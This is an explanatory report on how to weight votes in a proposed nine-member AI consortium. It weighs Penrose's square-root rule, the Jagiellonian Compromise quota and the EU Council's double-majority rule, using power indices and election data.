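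If citizens also decide independently of their compatriots, the expected margin is about 0.8 × √N, so the square-root rule follows from this aim as well. However, the independence assumption is unrealistic. It implies that a vote among 340 million Americans would typically end with a margin of about 14,700 people, or 0.004%, and a vote in New Zealand with a margin of about 1,800 people, or 0.04%.

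### How close real elections are

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the assumption on real elections in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. If it were true, percentage margins would be proportional to the number of voters raised to the power −0.5, so a state with 100 times as many voters would have margins a tenth as large. If margins did not depend on size, the exponent would be 0. For the American states in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent was −0.16, which means that a state with 100 times as many voters had margins about half as large.

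Gelman and colleagues repeated the analysis for American state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections from 1950 to 1998. All the exponents were closer to 0 than to −0.5, and a typical value was perhaps −0.1.

They attribute this to swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, and a large electorate does not average this out. To check, they adjusted each year's presidential results by congressional district so that the national vote was a tie, then shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and the exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what Penrose's assumption predicts. The square-root rule can therefore hold even if neighbours agree with one another, as long as opinion does not move together across the whole country.

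If percentage margins vary with population to the power −0.1, the chance of a tie varies with population to the power −0.9, so equal influence requires voting power proportional to population to the power 0.9. Gelman and colleagues conclude that proportional weights are basically fair and square-root weights are unfair to citizens of large states. The table applies several exponents to four of the nine founders.

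| Weights proportional to | US votes per New Zealand vote | US | Japan | Canada | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (equal votes) | 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| population^0.5 (Penrose) | 8.2 | 25.5% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 3.1% |
| population^0.84 (presidential elections) | 35 | 38.3% | 16.4% | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| population^0.9 (typical of all the elections) | 45 | 40.7% | 16.4% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
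| population | 68 | 44.7% | 16.3% | 5.4% | 0.7% |

The choice of exponent between 0.5 and 1 hardly matters to Japan. It mainly moves votes between the United States and the smaller members.

This may not apply to a consortium. The data come from contests between candidates and parties, and votes on single proposals may behave differently. More importantly, Gelman and colleagues treat a state's power as proportional to its votes, which they accept is reasonable only if no member dominates. The United States would dominate if the nine founders had votes in proportion to population and decided by simple majority. It would have 45% of the votes but 78% of the power on the Banzhaf index, and New Zealand would have no power. So even if Gelman and colleagues are right about elections, population weights could give Americans much more than equal influence.

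### What happens when citizens agree

Kirsch's collective-bias, or "common belief", model is a simple way to represent shared opinion. For each proposal, a country has a national mood, Z, between −1 and 1, and each citizen independently votes yes with probability (1 + Z)/2. The chance of a yes vote is therefore 50% if Z is 0 and 52% if Z is 0.04. In a large country, the average margin as a share of the population is almost exactly the average absolute value of Z.

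Suppose Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.04 and 0.04 in every country, so that the yes vote is always between about 48% and 52%. The average margin is then 2% of the population, or 6.8 million people in the United States and 100,000 in New Zealand. The ratio of these margins is 68, the same as the ratio of the populations, so the right weights are proportional to population. Even this mild shared mood makes the square-root rule wrong, because independent decisions produce much smaller margins.

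The mood may be weaker in larger countries, which tend to be more diverse. Kirsch finds that the right weights can follow any power of population from 0.5 to 1, depending on how quickly the mood weakens as population grows. In *Probabilistic Voting Models with Varying Speeds of Correlation Decay*, Toth (2022) constructs a version of the model in which the mood weakens at about the rate that fits Gelman and colleagues' data.

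Kirsch also considers citizens who influence one another directly, with a strength J. If J is below 1, the expected margin is still proportional to √N, but larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − J). If J is above 1, the population tends to vote mostly one way, and the right weight becomes proportional to N. The square-root rule therefore still holds when this influence is moderate, provided it is equally strong in every country.

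*On influence and compromise in two-tier voting systems* (Grimmett, 2018) uses the collective-bias model to test how robust the rule is. It distinguishes absolute influence from conditional influence. Absolute influence is the chance that a citizen could change the result by changing their own vote. Conditional influence is how much more likely a proposal is to pass when that citizen votes yes than when they vote no, and it takes into account that one person's yes is a sign that others will probably vote yes too.

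| How citizens vote | Absolute influence | Conditional influence |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 50% chance of yes | √(2/(πN)) | √(2/(πN)) |
| Shared chance of yes, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100% | 1/N | about 1/2 |
| Shared chance of yes, either one third or two thirds | shrinks exponentially with N | about 1/3 |

The two kinds of influence are equal only when citizens vote independently. In the polarised case in the last row, equalising absolute influence leads to absurd weights. Doubling a group from 101 to 201 people makes a tie about 500 times less likely, so the larger group would need about 500 times the power. Conditional influence avoids this problem. Multiplying it by N gives the expected margin, so the right weight in the last two rows is proportional to population. But it is odd to call citizens influential because they agree with everyone else, and Grimmett does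 not claim to know which definition is correct.

Grimmett calls the principles behind square-root weights and the Jagiellonian quota "arguably fragile and unrealistic", but offers no better system and says the problem needs political judgement as well as mathematics.

### Measuring how united a country is

In principle, one can estimate how strongly citizens influence one another and adjust the weights. In *Reconstruction of the Probability Measure and the Coupling Parameters*, Ballesteros, Mena and colleagues (2025) developed a method that infers the strength of interaction in each country from its past votes, and proved that the more cohesive of two equally large groups should have the larger weight. The exact calculation becomes exponentially harder as the population grows. In *Approximation Techniques for the Reconstruction of the Probability Measure*, Ballesteros, Naumkin and Toth (2025)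 found an approximation that takes the same amount of computation for any population, but it cannot give a precise estimate when the strength of interaction is close to the tipping point of 1.

This method would be difficult to use in a treaty. It needs a series of votes by the same population on separate proposals, and the United States has never held a national referendum. Also, if two countries were the same size but J was 0.75 in one and 0 in the other, the more united country would get twice the votes. A government could then gain votes in the consortium by suppressing disagreement at home, and few of its partners would accept that as fair.

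These methods also assume that opinions in different countries are independent, which is doubtful for nine countries that are mostly allies and share much of their news. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, allow citizens to influence one another across borders. When this influence is weak, each state's best weight is a common constant plus a term proportional to the square root of its population. This resembles the International Energy Agency's mixture of equal and weighted votes. When the influence is strong and pushes all the countries toward the same opinion, any weights are optimal, because the delegates nearly always agree. Kirsch and Langner reach a similar conclusion for collective bias that crosses borders. A consortium of countries with very similar publics could therefore choose its weights on other grounds without making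 its decisions much less representative.

### Maximising welfare instead of equalising influence

Instead of equalizing influence, a designer could choose the weights that leave citizens best off in total, counting a benefit for each person who gets the decision they want. According to *Fair Representation and a Linear Shapley Rule* (2016), Barberà and Jackson (2006) and Beisbart and Bovens (2007) found that a state's weight should then be proportional to how much the issue is expected to matter to its population as a whole. Square-root weights are best if citizens' preferences are independent, because supporters and opponents within each state mostly cancel out, but weights proportional to population are best if all the citizens of a state want the same thing.

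In *On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations*, Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2012) add that with independent preferences and a simple majority, square-root weights also give citizens of every state the same expected benefit. But proportional weights soon do better if people in larger states share their preferences with more of their compatriots. Kurz and colleagues find much the same when the council chooses a point on a scale, such as the size of a budget, instead of voting yes or no. The goals of equal influence and maximum welfare therefore support similar weights, which in both cases depend on how much citizens of the same state agree.

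Koriyama and co-authors (2013) depart from this pattern. They assume that each extra decision that goes a citizen's way is worth less than the one before, as Kikuchi (2022) explains in *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*. An additional win is then worth more to New Zealanders who usually lose than to Americans who usually win. This generally favours weights that rise more slowly than population, even if citizens of the same state agree. The exact weights depend on how quickly the value of each extra win falls, so they need not follow the square root.

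Kikuchi's analysis also lets us estimate how much welfare is lost by choosing the wrong weights. Suppose percentage margins follow the same pattern in countries of every size, so that proportional weights are best. With many countries, the welfare that any other weights achieve depends on their "cosine proportionality". This is the sum of each country's population times its weight, divided by the square root of the product of the sum of squared populations and the sum of squared weights. Exactly proportional weights score 1.

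For the nine founders, square-root weights score 0.93 and equal votes score 0.66. This suggests that square-root weights would achieve about 93% of the welfare gain that proportional weights offer over tossing a coin. The figure is rough, because the result is for bodies with many members and the consortium has only nine, one of them very large. Still, it suggests that even if critics of square-root weights are right about how citizens vote, a consortium would lose little welfare by using those weights and much more by using equal votes.

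### Should a treaty reflect how people vote today?

Defenders of the rule accept that real citizens do not decide independently. Życzkowski and Słomczyński argue that the links between voters differ from issue to issue and change over time, so it is hard to design a rival system that accounts for them properly. Kirsch argues that even perfect knowledge of today's links would help little, because a constitution should last a long time and the links can change within a few years. Kirsch also suggests that citizens are becoming more independent as churches, parties and unions lose influence.

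This is a convincing reply to anyone who wants to measure each country's unity and write it into a treaty, but it is less convincing against Gelman and colleagues. Their data on the US House of Representatives run from 1896 to 1992, and they found the same weak link between electorate size and margin in several kinds of election on two continents, so it looks more like a permanent feature of large electorates than a passing pattern. Independent voting is also an assumption about how people behave, and it predicts margins that almost never occur in large countries.

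Kirsch also prefers the square root because protecting small countries from large ones seems more important than the reverse. This is a value judgement and does not depend on any model of voters. It also seems more relevant to a consortium in which one member has 45% of the people than to the EU, where the largest member has a far smaller share. Seen this way, square-root weights are a compromise between treating states equally and treating citizens equally. The ratio of American to New Zealand votes is 1 with equal votes, 8.2 with square-root weights and 68 with population weights, so each step multiplies it by the same factor.

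Sweden seems to have had a similar idea when it proposed roughly square-root weights for the EU Council in 2000. Machover says Sweden merely wanted a convenient way to give larger states more votes in total but fewer per person, and did not intend to apply Penrose's theory. Sweden's reasoning is probably the best defence of the rule for an AI consortium, although it gives up the claim that square roots make citizens exactly equal.

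### Secret and security decisions

Penrose's derivation also requires delegates to follow the majority of their citizens. Kirsch admits that this "may be a little naive in practice". The assumption is especially doubtful for an AI consortium, which would often vote on matters its citizens know nothing about, such as a theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) or worrying test results from an unreleased system. Any conclusions drawn from this are inferences rather than research findings.

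If the public has no opinion on a question, the delegate has no national majority to follow and a citizen has no tie to break. Citizens can still influence secret decisions by choosing the government that makes them. The tie that matters is then one in a national election. Gelman and colleagues studied something close to this case, and their results favour weights nearer to population than to its square root.

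Delegates might instead try to serve their citizens' interests. If a decision affects everyone in a country similarly, for example by cutting off its access to the consortium's models, the welfare argument again favours weighting votes by population. But a dangerous system could harm people in all nine countries. The members would then want the same outcome and disagree mainly about the facts, such as whether the system is safe to release. Delegates from larger countries are no more likely to be right about that, so equal votes, or votes for technical experts, would be easier to defend than any weights based on population.

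Kurz and colleagues mention that different policy areas could use different weights. A consortium could use square-root weights for questions that the public can debate, such as what a released model may do, and another formula for security. It would then need a rule for deciding which questions count as security, and a member that did better under one formula would have a reason to argue that more questions belong under it.

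## Setting the threshold: the Jagiellonian Compromise

Square-root votes do not guarantee square-root power, because the same votes carry different power under different quotas.

Kurth (2007), in *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, gives an example with four imaginary countries, A, B, C and D, which have 20.3, 6.3, 4.0 and 1.0 million people. Votes are proportional to the square root of population, so A has 45.05% of them, B 25.03%, C 20.03% and D 9.89%. The table shows each country's share of voting power, measured by the Banzhaf index, under six quotas.

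| Quota | A | B | C | D | Mean discrepancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 50% | 17% | 17% | 17% | 6.2 |
| 54.95% | 42% | 25% | 25% | 8% | 3.1 |
| 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 9.3 |
| 68% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 6.1 |
| 72% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 6.2 |
| 95% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.8 |

With a quota of 60%, A can pass a proposal with either B or C, and D's vote never matters. With a quota of 72%, A and B together fall just short and need either C or D. D then has as much power as B, although B has two and a half times as many votes.

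### Matching power to votes

Karol Życzkowski and Wojciech Słomczyński, a physicist and a mathematician at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, used this effect to choose a quota. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), in *Voting in the European Union*, kept the square-root weights fixed and looked for the quota at which each state's power comes closest to its share of the votes. Their measure of the fit is the mean discrepancy in the last column of the table:

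mean discrepancy = √(average of (power − weight)² over all members)

A computer calculates every member's Banzhaf index at each possible quota, and the best quota is the one where the indices differ least from the members' shares of the voting weight. In Kurth's example the best quota is 54.95%, but the fit is still poor because four countries can combine in only 16 ways.

Voting power matches weight much more closely in a larger body. For the EU's 25 members in 2004, the best quota was 62.0%. For 27 members it was about 61.5%, and Słomczyński and Życzkowski found that at that quota no state's power differed from its weight by more than about 0.01 percentage points. The press named the proposal the Jagiellonian Compromise. It would have given the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice voting rule then in force, but less than the double majority in the draft EU constitution.

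The method depends on the choice of power index. Życzkowski and Słomczyński note that the discrepancy has no such minimum under the Shapley–Shubik index. That index is better suited to votes on dividing money or computing time, so the case for the "best" quota is weaker for those votes.

### Two formulas for the quota

Two formulas give nearly the same quota without searching through 134 million combinations. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007) explain the first in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*.

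Suppose every member votes yes or no at random. The yes side then gets half of the votes on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from that average, is σ = ½√(sum of w²), where w is each member's share of the votes. If there are many members and none has a very large share, the yes total roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve.

A member with share w is decisive when the other yes votes add up to at least q − w but less than q. Its power is therefore the area of a strip of width w under the curve for the other members' votes. The middle of this strip is equally far from the peak for every member, because leaving out a larger member also moves the peak further. If the curve were straight across the strip, the area would be almost exactly proportional to w, and power would match votes. The normal curve is straightest one standard deviation from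 its peak, where it stops bending downwards and starts bending upwards. The quota should therefore be ½ + σ. With square-root weights and populations N, this becomes

q ≈ ½ × (1 + √(sum of N) / (sum of √N))

The EU's 27 members had a total population of 494.9 million in the 2007 figures, and the square root of that total is about 22,250. The square roots of the 27 populations add up to about 96,070. The formula therefore gives a threshold of ½ × (1 + 22,250/96,070), or 61.6%.

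This quota changes slightly whenever populations do, which would be awkward in a treaty. Życzkowski and Słomczyński therefore averaged the formula over all possible ways of dividing a population among M states, treating each as equally likely. The result depends only on the number of members:

q ≈ ½ + 1/√(πM)

| EU membership | Best quota, by computer search | Formula using populations | Formula using number of members |
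|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (1995) | 64.4% | 64.9% | 64.6% |
| 25 (2004) | 62.0% | 62.2% | 61.3% |
| 27 (2007) | 61.5% | 61.6% | 60.9% |

The quota falls toward 50% as a body gains members. For a given number of members M, the first formula gives its lowest quota when all members are the same size. That quota is ½ + 1/(2√M), which is 59.6% for 27 members and 66.7% for nine.

### Can nine members use these formulas?

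For the nine founders in MacAskill's note, with populations in millions, the square root of the total population is 27.6 and the square roots of the individual populations add up to 72.3. The first formula gives a quota of 69.1% and the second gives 68.8%.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. Nine members can combine in only 512 ways, so their vote totals form uneven steps rather than a smooth curve. The derivation also assumes that each country's population is small compared with the total, which is roughly true in the EU but hardly true in a consortium where one member has nearly half the people.

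Kurz and Napel (2012), in *Heuristic and exact solutions to the inverse power index problem*, tested the formulas on the EU and its predecessors at seven dates, including 1973, when there were nine members. They added up the gaps between each state's actual share of the power and its ideal square-root share. For 1973, the total was 6.6 percentage points under a simple majority. The population formula barely improved on this, at 6.0 points, and the formula based on the number of members was slightly worse, at 7.0. For the 27 members of 2011, both formulas did much better than a simple majority, with totals of 0.06 and 0.25 points respectively, compared with 1.8.

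The nine founders benefit from a higher quota because one of them is very large. Under a simple majority, the total gap would be 10.0 points, mostly because the United States would have 30% of the power with 25% of the votes. A quota of 69.1% reduces the gap to 5.8 points, but a two-thirds quota reduces it to 2.6. The formulas seem to give quotas that are slightly too high for small bodies. In simulations of random unions with ten members, Słomczyński and Życzkowski found an average best quota of 66.0%, while the second formula gives 67.8%, although they drew the populations from a somewhat different distribution.

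A consortium of nine should therefore use the formulas for a first estimate and then count the combinations, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. A two-thirds threshold also has the advantage of needing no explanation.

A designer can get an even closer fit by adjusting the weights as well. For the nine members of 1973, Kurz and Napel found weights and a quota that reduced the total gap to 1.0 point. But they found those weights by computer search, so a government could no longer check its votes with a pocket calculator.

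### Rounding the votes

Square roots are rarely whole numbers, so a treaty has to round them, and this can change which coalitions win. In Kurth's four-country example, B, C and D together have 54.95% of the votes, and A and D have 54.94%. The best quota falls between these totals, so B, C and D can pass a proposal but A and D cannot. After rounding to the nearest 0.1%, A and D have 55.0% and B, C and D have 54.9%, so no quota can let B, C and D pass a proposal while blocking A and D. The best quota jumps to somewhere between 65.1% and 70.1%, and the smallest possible discrepancy doubles to 6.1 points. In a second example with slightly different populations, rounding happens to halve the discrepancy.

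For the EU, Kurth found that the best quota lay in an interval about two billionths wide, near 61.4966%. Rounding made very little difference as long as the weights, written as fractions of 1, kept more than four decimal places. Seven places were best with the 2007 populations and four with those of 2006, so Kurth concludes that keeping the discrepancy as small as possible would require new rounding and a new quota every year. No government would notice the benefit, and Machover points out that any quota between 55% and 69% would give the EU a rule almost as fair as the Jagiellonian Compromise.

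Rounding is a more practical problem for nine members. If each founder gets the square root of its population in millions, rounded to a whole number, the votes are 18, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 2, or 70 in total. The first formula then gives a quota of 48.3 votes. The United States and the Netherlands, which have 22 votes between them, can block a proposal if the quota is rounded up to 49 but not if it is rounded down to 48. The treaty should therefore state the votes and the quota as whole numbers, and the negotiators should calculate each member's power from those numbers, not the unrounded ones.

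### What a high quota costs

The Jagiellonian quota is one standard deviation above the average, and about 15.9% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. In a large body, roughly 16% of all combinations of yes and no votes therefore pass a proposal, however many members there are. For the nine founders, the figure is 17% at a quota of 69.1%. A quota of two thirds would raise it to about 21%. A quota of 75% would lower it to about 10% and give the United States a sole veto.

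These percentages help compare rules but don't predict how often a council will agree, since governments usually negotiate before they vote. For the EU's 27 members, Kurth calculated that 16.4% of combinations would pass under the Jagiellonian Compromise, 12.8% under the double majority and 2.0% under the Treaty of Nice. If at least 15 of the 27 states also had to vote yes, the best quota for square-root weights would rise to 68.3% and only 5.7% of combinations would pass. If at least 20 states had to vote yes, fewer than one in a thousand would pass.

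Machover warns that the EU Council's power to act becomes dangerously small once the quota reaches about 73%. A high quota also makes the Council's decisions go against the majority of citizens more often or by wider margins, because a minority of states can keep a policy that most people want to change.

Governments still tend to prefer high quotas, because they care more about stopping what they dislike than about passing what they want. In the EU, the four largest states wanted to be able to block together, which would have required a quota of about 67% with square-root weights. Machover also thinks a two-thirds quota is reasonable for especially important decisions. Since a wide range of quotas is nearly as fair, he advises supporters of the square root to leave the exact figure to politicians. This advice is sensible for an AI consortium too, although with nine members someone should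 check how much voting power each member would have under each proposed quota.

### Why governments rejected it

Sweden made the first attempt, before the Nice summit of December 2000. The Irish Times' *An elegant Swedish model for weighted voting* presented the plan as a way to settle quarrels over prestige. France, with 58 million people, insisted on having as many votes as Germany, with 82 million. Square-root weights would have given Germany about 19% more votes than France. The proposed quota was 71.57%, which Machover considers too high for power to follow votes closely. Few governments supported the plan, and the Treaty of Nice gave France and Germany 29 votes each.

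Poland tried again in 2007, this time with the full Jagiellonian Compromise. Its prime minister, Jarosław Kaczyński, said his government was "ready to die" for the square root, according to a press report by Taylor. Germany, which held the EU presidency, refused to consider the proposal. The Czech Republic wanted a different rule from the one in the failed constitution but did not endorse square roots. At the June summit Poland was almost alone, and the other governments kept the double majority.

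The largest states had an obvious reason to refuse the compromise. In the comparison by Słomczyński and Życzkowski, Germany had 11.9% of the power under the double majority and would have had 9.5% under the compromise. France, Britain and Italy would also have lost power, as would the smallest states. Malta's share, for example, would have fallen from 1.6% to 0.7%. But the 16 countries from Spain down to Ireland would all have gained. Most members stood to benefit, so self-interest cannot fully explain why Poland was isolated. Any of the largest states could have blocked the compromise anyway, because changing an EU treaty requires every member's consent.

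The rule was also hard to explain. VoxEU, an economics site that defended the square root, quoted a *Financial Times* columnist who found that the idea "combines obscurity, absurdity and vehemence". Machover thinks that most people can follow how the weights are calculated, even if they wonder why the square root is used. The quota is harder to explain, because justifying it takes mathematics that few politicians or officials know. Scientific support did not make up for this, although almost 50 scientists had signed an open letter against the double majority during the earlier negotiations on the constitution, according to *Is the double majority really double*.

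The Hungarian think tank Századvég revived the compromise in 2021, during the EU's public consultation on its future. Its *Proposal for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union* recommended a quota of 61% and estimated that more than 17% of combinations of member states would pass. It also calculated that the combined power of Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia would rise from 13% to 16%, although its figures predated Britain's departure from the EU. Like Poland before it, Századvég argued on grounds of fairness for a rule that would benefit its own country.

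An AI consortium would face a stronger form of the large states' objection. Square-root weights would give the United States only about half the vote share it has in MacAskill's note. The country could also decline to join, whereas Germany was already a member when it refused the square root. The partners would probably have to offer it something else, such as a guaranteed veto on a few subjects. But new members of a consortium would not yet have voting rights to lose, and the two-thirds quota that suits the nine founders is much easier to defend in public than 61.5%.

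## Requiring a majority of states and of population: the EU Council's rule

Since November 2014, the EU Council has made most of its decisions by double majority, which EU governments preferred to square-root weights. Passing a law under this rule requires majorities of both states and population, so neither a few large states nor many small ones can pass it against everyone else.

### The conditions in the treaties

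Under the main rule, in Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), a decision passes if at least 55% of the Council's members, and no fewer than fifteen, vote for it and those members represent at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council has 27 members, so 55% currently also means 15 states. About 80% of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. Taxation, most foreign policy and the admission of new members still require unanimity.

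The Council updates the population figures every January. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the EU's population at 452.2 million for 2026, so the states voting yes must have at least 293.9 million people. Opponents can block a proposal with states that have about 158.3 million people between them, or with any 13 states, even the 13 smallest, which together have less than 10% of the population.

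Under the four-member clause, a blocking minority must include at least four states. A smaller group cannot block a proposal, even if the states in favor have less than 65% of the EU's population. For example, if 24 states vote yes and three vote no, the proposal passes regardless of the three states' population.

All this applies only when the proposal comes from the European Commission, the EU's executive, or from the High Representative, its foreign policy chief. For proposals from anyone else, Article 238 in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016) raises the required share of members to 72%, or 20 states, and leaves the population quota at 65%. Any eight states can then block a proposal, even the eight smallest, which have about 3% of the population. Of all possible combinations of the 27 members, 35% contain at least 15 states but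 fewer than 1% contain at least 20, so it matters a great deal who makes the proposal.

The treaties contain no explanation for the difference, but it presumably reflects a belief that the Commission will consider the interests of states that might be outvoted. An AI consortium would have no such body unless its founders created one. They would have to decide whether a proposal from one member, perhaps the leading state, should pass as easily as one from a neutral secretariat.

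Article 238 also covers votes in which only some members take part, such as those on the euro. The percentages then apply to the participants, and a blocking minority must have at least one member more than the smallest number that can represent over 35% of their population. In the full Council, Germany and France together have 33.7% of the EU's present population, so it takes three members to exceed 35%. The general formula would therefore require four members, as the four-member clause does.

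### Abstaining

Both quotas are shares of all the members, not just of those who vote yes or no, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Under unanimity, an abstention instead helps the supporters, because Article 238 allows a decision to pass when some members abstain.

In September 2026, Germany campaigned for governments to abstain on foreign policy decisions they dislike instead of vetoing them, according to Euractiv's *Les Allemands proposent un plan à l'UE pour contourner les vetos nationaux* (2026). The Netherlands, Luxembourg and France supported its letter on the proposal. Germany has long wanted to end unanimity in foreign policy, which annoys small states that see their veto as possible protection.

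Members who fall somewhat short of a blocking minority can still delay a decision, though they cannot prevent it. If they object to a vote, a text attached to the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* requires the Council to keep discussing the matter and try to find a satisfactory solution within a reasonable time.

### What the rule replaced

Under the Treaty of Nice, a proposal in the 27-member Council needed 255 of 345 negotiated votes, 14 states and 62% of the population. *Invariably Suboptimal* (Kirsch and Langner, 2018) explains that the negotiated votes mattered most, because a proposal with enough of them nearly always met the other two conditions. The double majority replaced these votes, which governments had to renegotiate at every enlargement, with population figures that anyone can look up. It also shifted a lot of voting power between states. On the 2008 populations,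 Germany's Banzhaf index rose from 7.8% to 11.5% and Malta's from 0.9% to 1.6%, while Poland's fell from 7.4% to 5.6% and Greece's from 3.7% to 2.9%. The transition lasted until March 2017.

### Why the middle loses

Kovács and colleagues calculated both power indices for the 27 current members using 2023 populations. The table compares some of their results with the shares the square-root rule would produce from the same populations.

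| Member | Population | Banzhaf | Square-root share | Banzhaf compared with square root | Shapley–Shubik |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% | +21% | 18.1% |
| France | 15.2% | 10.1% | 9.0% | +12% | 13.6% |
| Spain | 10.7% | 7.7% | 7.6% | +1% | 9.3% |
| Poland | 8.2% | 6.2% | 6.6% | −6% | 6.6% |
| Netherlands | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.6% | −18% | 3.6% |
| Czechia | 2.4% | 3.0% | 3.6% | −17% | 2.5% |
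| Latvia | 0.4% | 1.9% | 1.5% | +26% | 1.1% |
| Malta | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.8% | more than double | 0.8% |

The four largest members and the seven smallest have more power than the square-root rule would give them. The 15 members from Poland down to Ireland have less, and Croatia has about the same.

This happens because a state gets power from both counts. The count of states gives every member the same amount, and the count of people gives each member an amount roughly proportional to its population. Adding 1.7 percentage points to 0.55 times a member's share of the population reproduces, to within 0.2 points, every Banzhaf index that Kovács and colleagues report. Malta's power comes almost entirely from the fixed 1.7 points, while Germany's comes mostly from its population.

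On a graph of power against population, this formula is a straight line, while the square root is a curve that climbs steeply at first and then flattens. The line crosses the curve at about 0.9% and 10.7% of the EU's population, almost exactly the shares of Croatia and Spain. The line is below the curve between those points and above it elsewhere, so the formula gives mid-sized states less power than the square root would, and the smallest and largest states more.

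Słomczyński and Życzkowski point out that Penrose noticed half of this in a 1952 book. He considered a world assembly that would vote on every decision twice, once by population and once with one vote per country, and warned that this "would tend to favour large countries". The sentence they quote does not mention the smallest countries, which gain the most in proportion to their size.

### A yardstick that favours Germany's case

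Petróczy and Csató (2026), in *Voting power in the Council of the European Union*, prefer to compare a member's Shapley–Shubik index with its share of the population. By this standard Germany has slightly too little power, not too much, with 17.9% of the total power and 18.6% of the population. Twenty members have more than their share, but only a quarter of the EU's citizens live in them.

Petróczy and Csató's first argument for this standard comes from Philip Straffin, who in 1977 linked each index to a model of how voters behave. In both models, every voter has some probability of voting yes. If each voter's probability is drawn separately at random, a voter's chance of being decisive equals its absolute Banzhaf index. If all voters share one randomly drawn probability, the chance equals the Shapley–Shubik index. The shared probability measures how acceptable a proposal is, so some proposals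 appeal to nearly everyone and others to nearly no one. Petróczy and Csató think the Council is closer to this second model, because a proposal that some governments like is more likely to please the rest.

Their second argument uses a 2018 model by Sascha Kurz and co-authors. In the model, citizens have preferred positions on a scale, delegates vote for the middle position in their country, and opinions are correlated within each country but independent between countries. If the council is large, a delegate's chance of being decisive approaches its Shapley–Shubik index. Citizens then have equal influence if the delegates' indices are proportional to their countries' populations.

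These arguments rest on conflicting assumptions. In Straffin's model, governments tend to agree with one another, which leads to the Shapley–Shubik index, whereas in Kurz's, opinions in different countries are independent. Either assumption might describe some votes fairly well, but a designer cannot rely on both at once. The case for comparing power with population therefore depends mostly on how united each country's citizens are, as it did in the dispute over Penrose's rule.

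Poland has too little voting power by either standard. Its Shapley–Shubik index is 19% below its share of the population, a larger shortfall than any other member's, and its Banzhaf index is below its square-root share. The Polish government could therefore have complained about the double majority in 2007 without mentioning square roots.

### Moving the two quotas

Since both quotas came from political bargaining, other values might work better. Petróczy and Csató recalculated every member's Shapley–Shubik index for population quotas from 51% to 80% and state quotas from 11 to 20. Germany almost always gains power from a higher population quota or a lower state quota, and Malta gains from a higher state quota. The Netherlands and Romania, with about 4% of the population each, have nearly the same power whatever the quotas are, so their governments could judge a reform almost entirely by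 how well the Council would work.

Under the present rule, 13.2% of the possible combinations of member states can pass a decision. Lowering both quotas together makes decisions much easier to pass and hardly changes any member's voting power, because large states lose about as much from one change as they gain from the other. The table shows the five pairs of quotas that keep the largest loss of power for any member smallest.

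| Population quota | States needed | Combinations that pass | Worst-hit member and its loss of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 14 | 20.8% | Spain, 2.0% |
| 64% | 15 | 14.2% | Poland, 2.5% |
| 72% | 17 | 4.2% | Austria, 3.2% |
| 57% | 13 | 30.1% | Germany, 3.2% |
| 67% | 16 | 8.8% | Romania, 3.2% |

The losses are shares of a member's present power, so Spain would lose 2% of its 9%. Requiring 14 states and 61% of the population looks like the best of these options. It would let over 50% more combinations pass, and 14 is still a majority of 27. Requiring only 13 states would make decisions even easier, but 13 is not a majority, and small members might reasonably see that as breaking the original bargain.

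In September 2023 a Franco-German working group recommended setting both quotas at 60%. A proposal would then need 17 states instead of 15, because 60% of 27 is 16.2, even though the change sounds small and likely to make decisions easier. Petróczy and Csató found that only 8.4% of combinations of states would pass and that power would shift strongly toward small states. They say the group had not examined the effects of its recommendation.

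Extreme pairs of thresholds can also defeat the purpose of counting both states and population. If a proposal needed only 11 or 12 states but a high share of the population, power would be divided among states more unequally than population is. Every pair that makes decisions easier than they are now reduces the power of either most states or the states where most people live, so it will always have opponents with a plausible grievance, although under some pairs the grievance would be small.

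Kirsch and Langner tested whether different quotas could bring the double majority close to the square-root rule. They tried every state quota from 14 to 18 with population quotas from 51% to 85%, in steps of 0.1 percentage points. They measured the misfit as the sum of squared differences between each member's Banzhaf index and its square-root share. The best pair, 17 states and 77.5% of the population, reduced the misfit by 58%, but at least one member still had more than twice its square-root share, and only 2.2% of combinations of members could pass a proposal. The heavily negotiated Nice rules had about half the misfit of the double majority.

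This search failed because changing the quotas changes how much power comes from each count, which, roughly speaking, tilts the straight line but does not bend it into a curve. A designer who wants to keep a count of states and also come close to the square root should change the weights in the other count. Kirsch and Langner tested this too, with square-root weights and a requirement of 14 states. At a quota of 64.7%, no member's power was more than 12% away from its square-root share, and 10.4% of combinations of members could pass a proposal.

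### Twenty combinations out of 134 million

The four-member clause hardly affects these figures. It matters only when exactly three members with more than 35% of the population oppose everyone else. Kovács and colleagues cite a count of 19 such cases, and Petróczy and Csató give 21 or 22, depending on the year of the population data. With the official 2026 population figures, there are 20 out of about 134 million combinations. Most researchers therefore leave the clause out of their calculations.

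The number of combinations is a poor guide to why governments wanted the clause, though. Germany is in 18 of the 20 combinations and France is in 15. Without the clause, those two could block any proposal with the help of one more country the size of Bulgaria. The clause prevents even Germany, France and Italy, which have 47% of the EU's people, from blocking a proposal that the other 24 countries support. The Banzhaf index gives these 20 combinations the same weight as millions of others that no one would expect to see.

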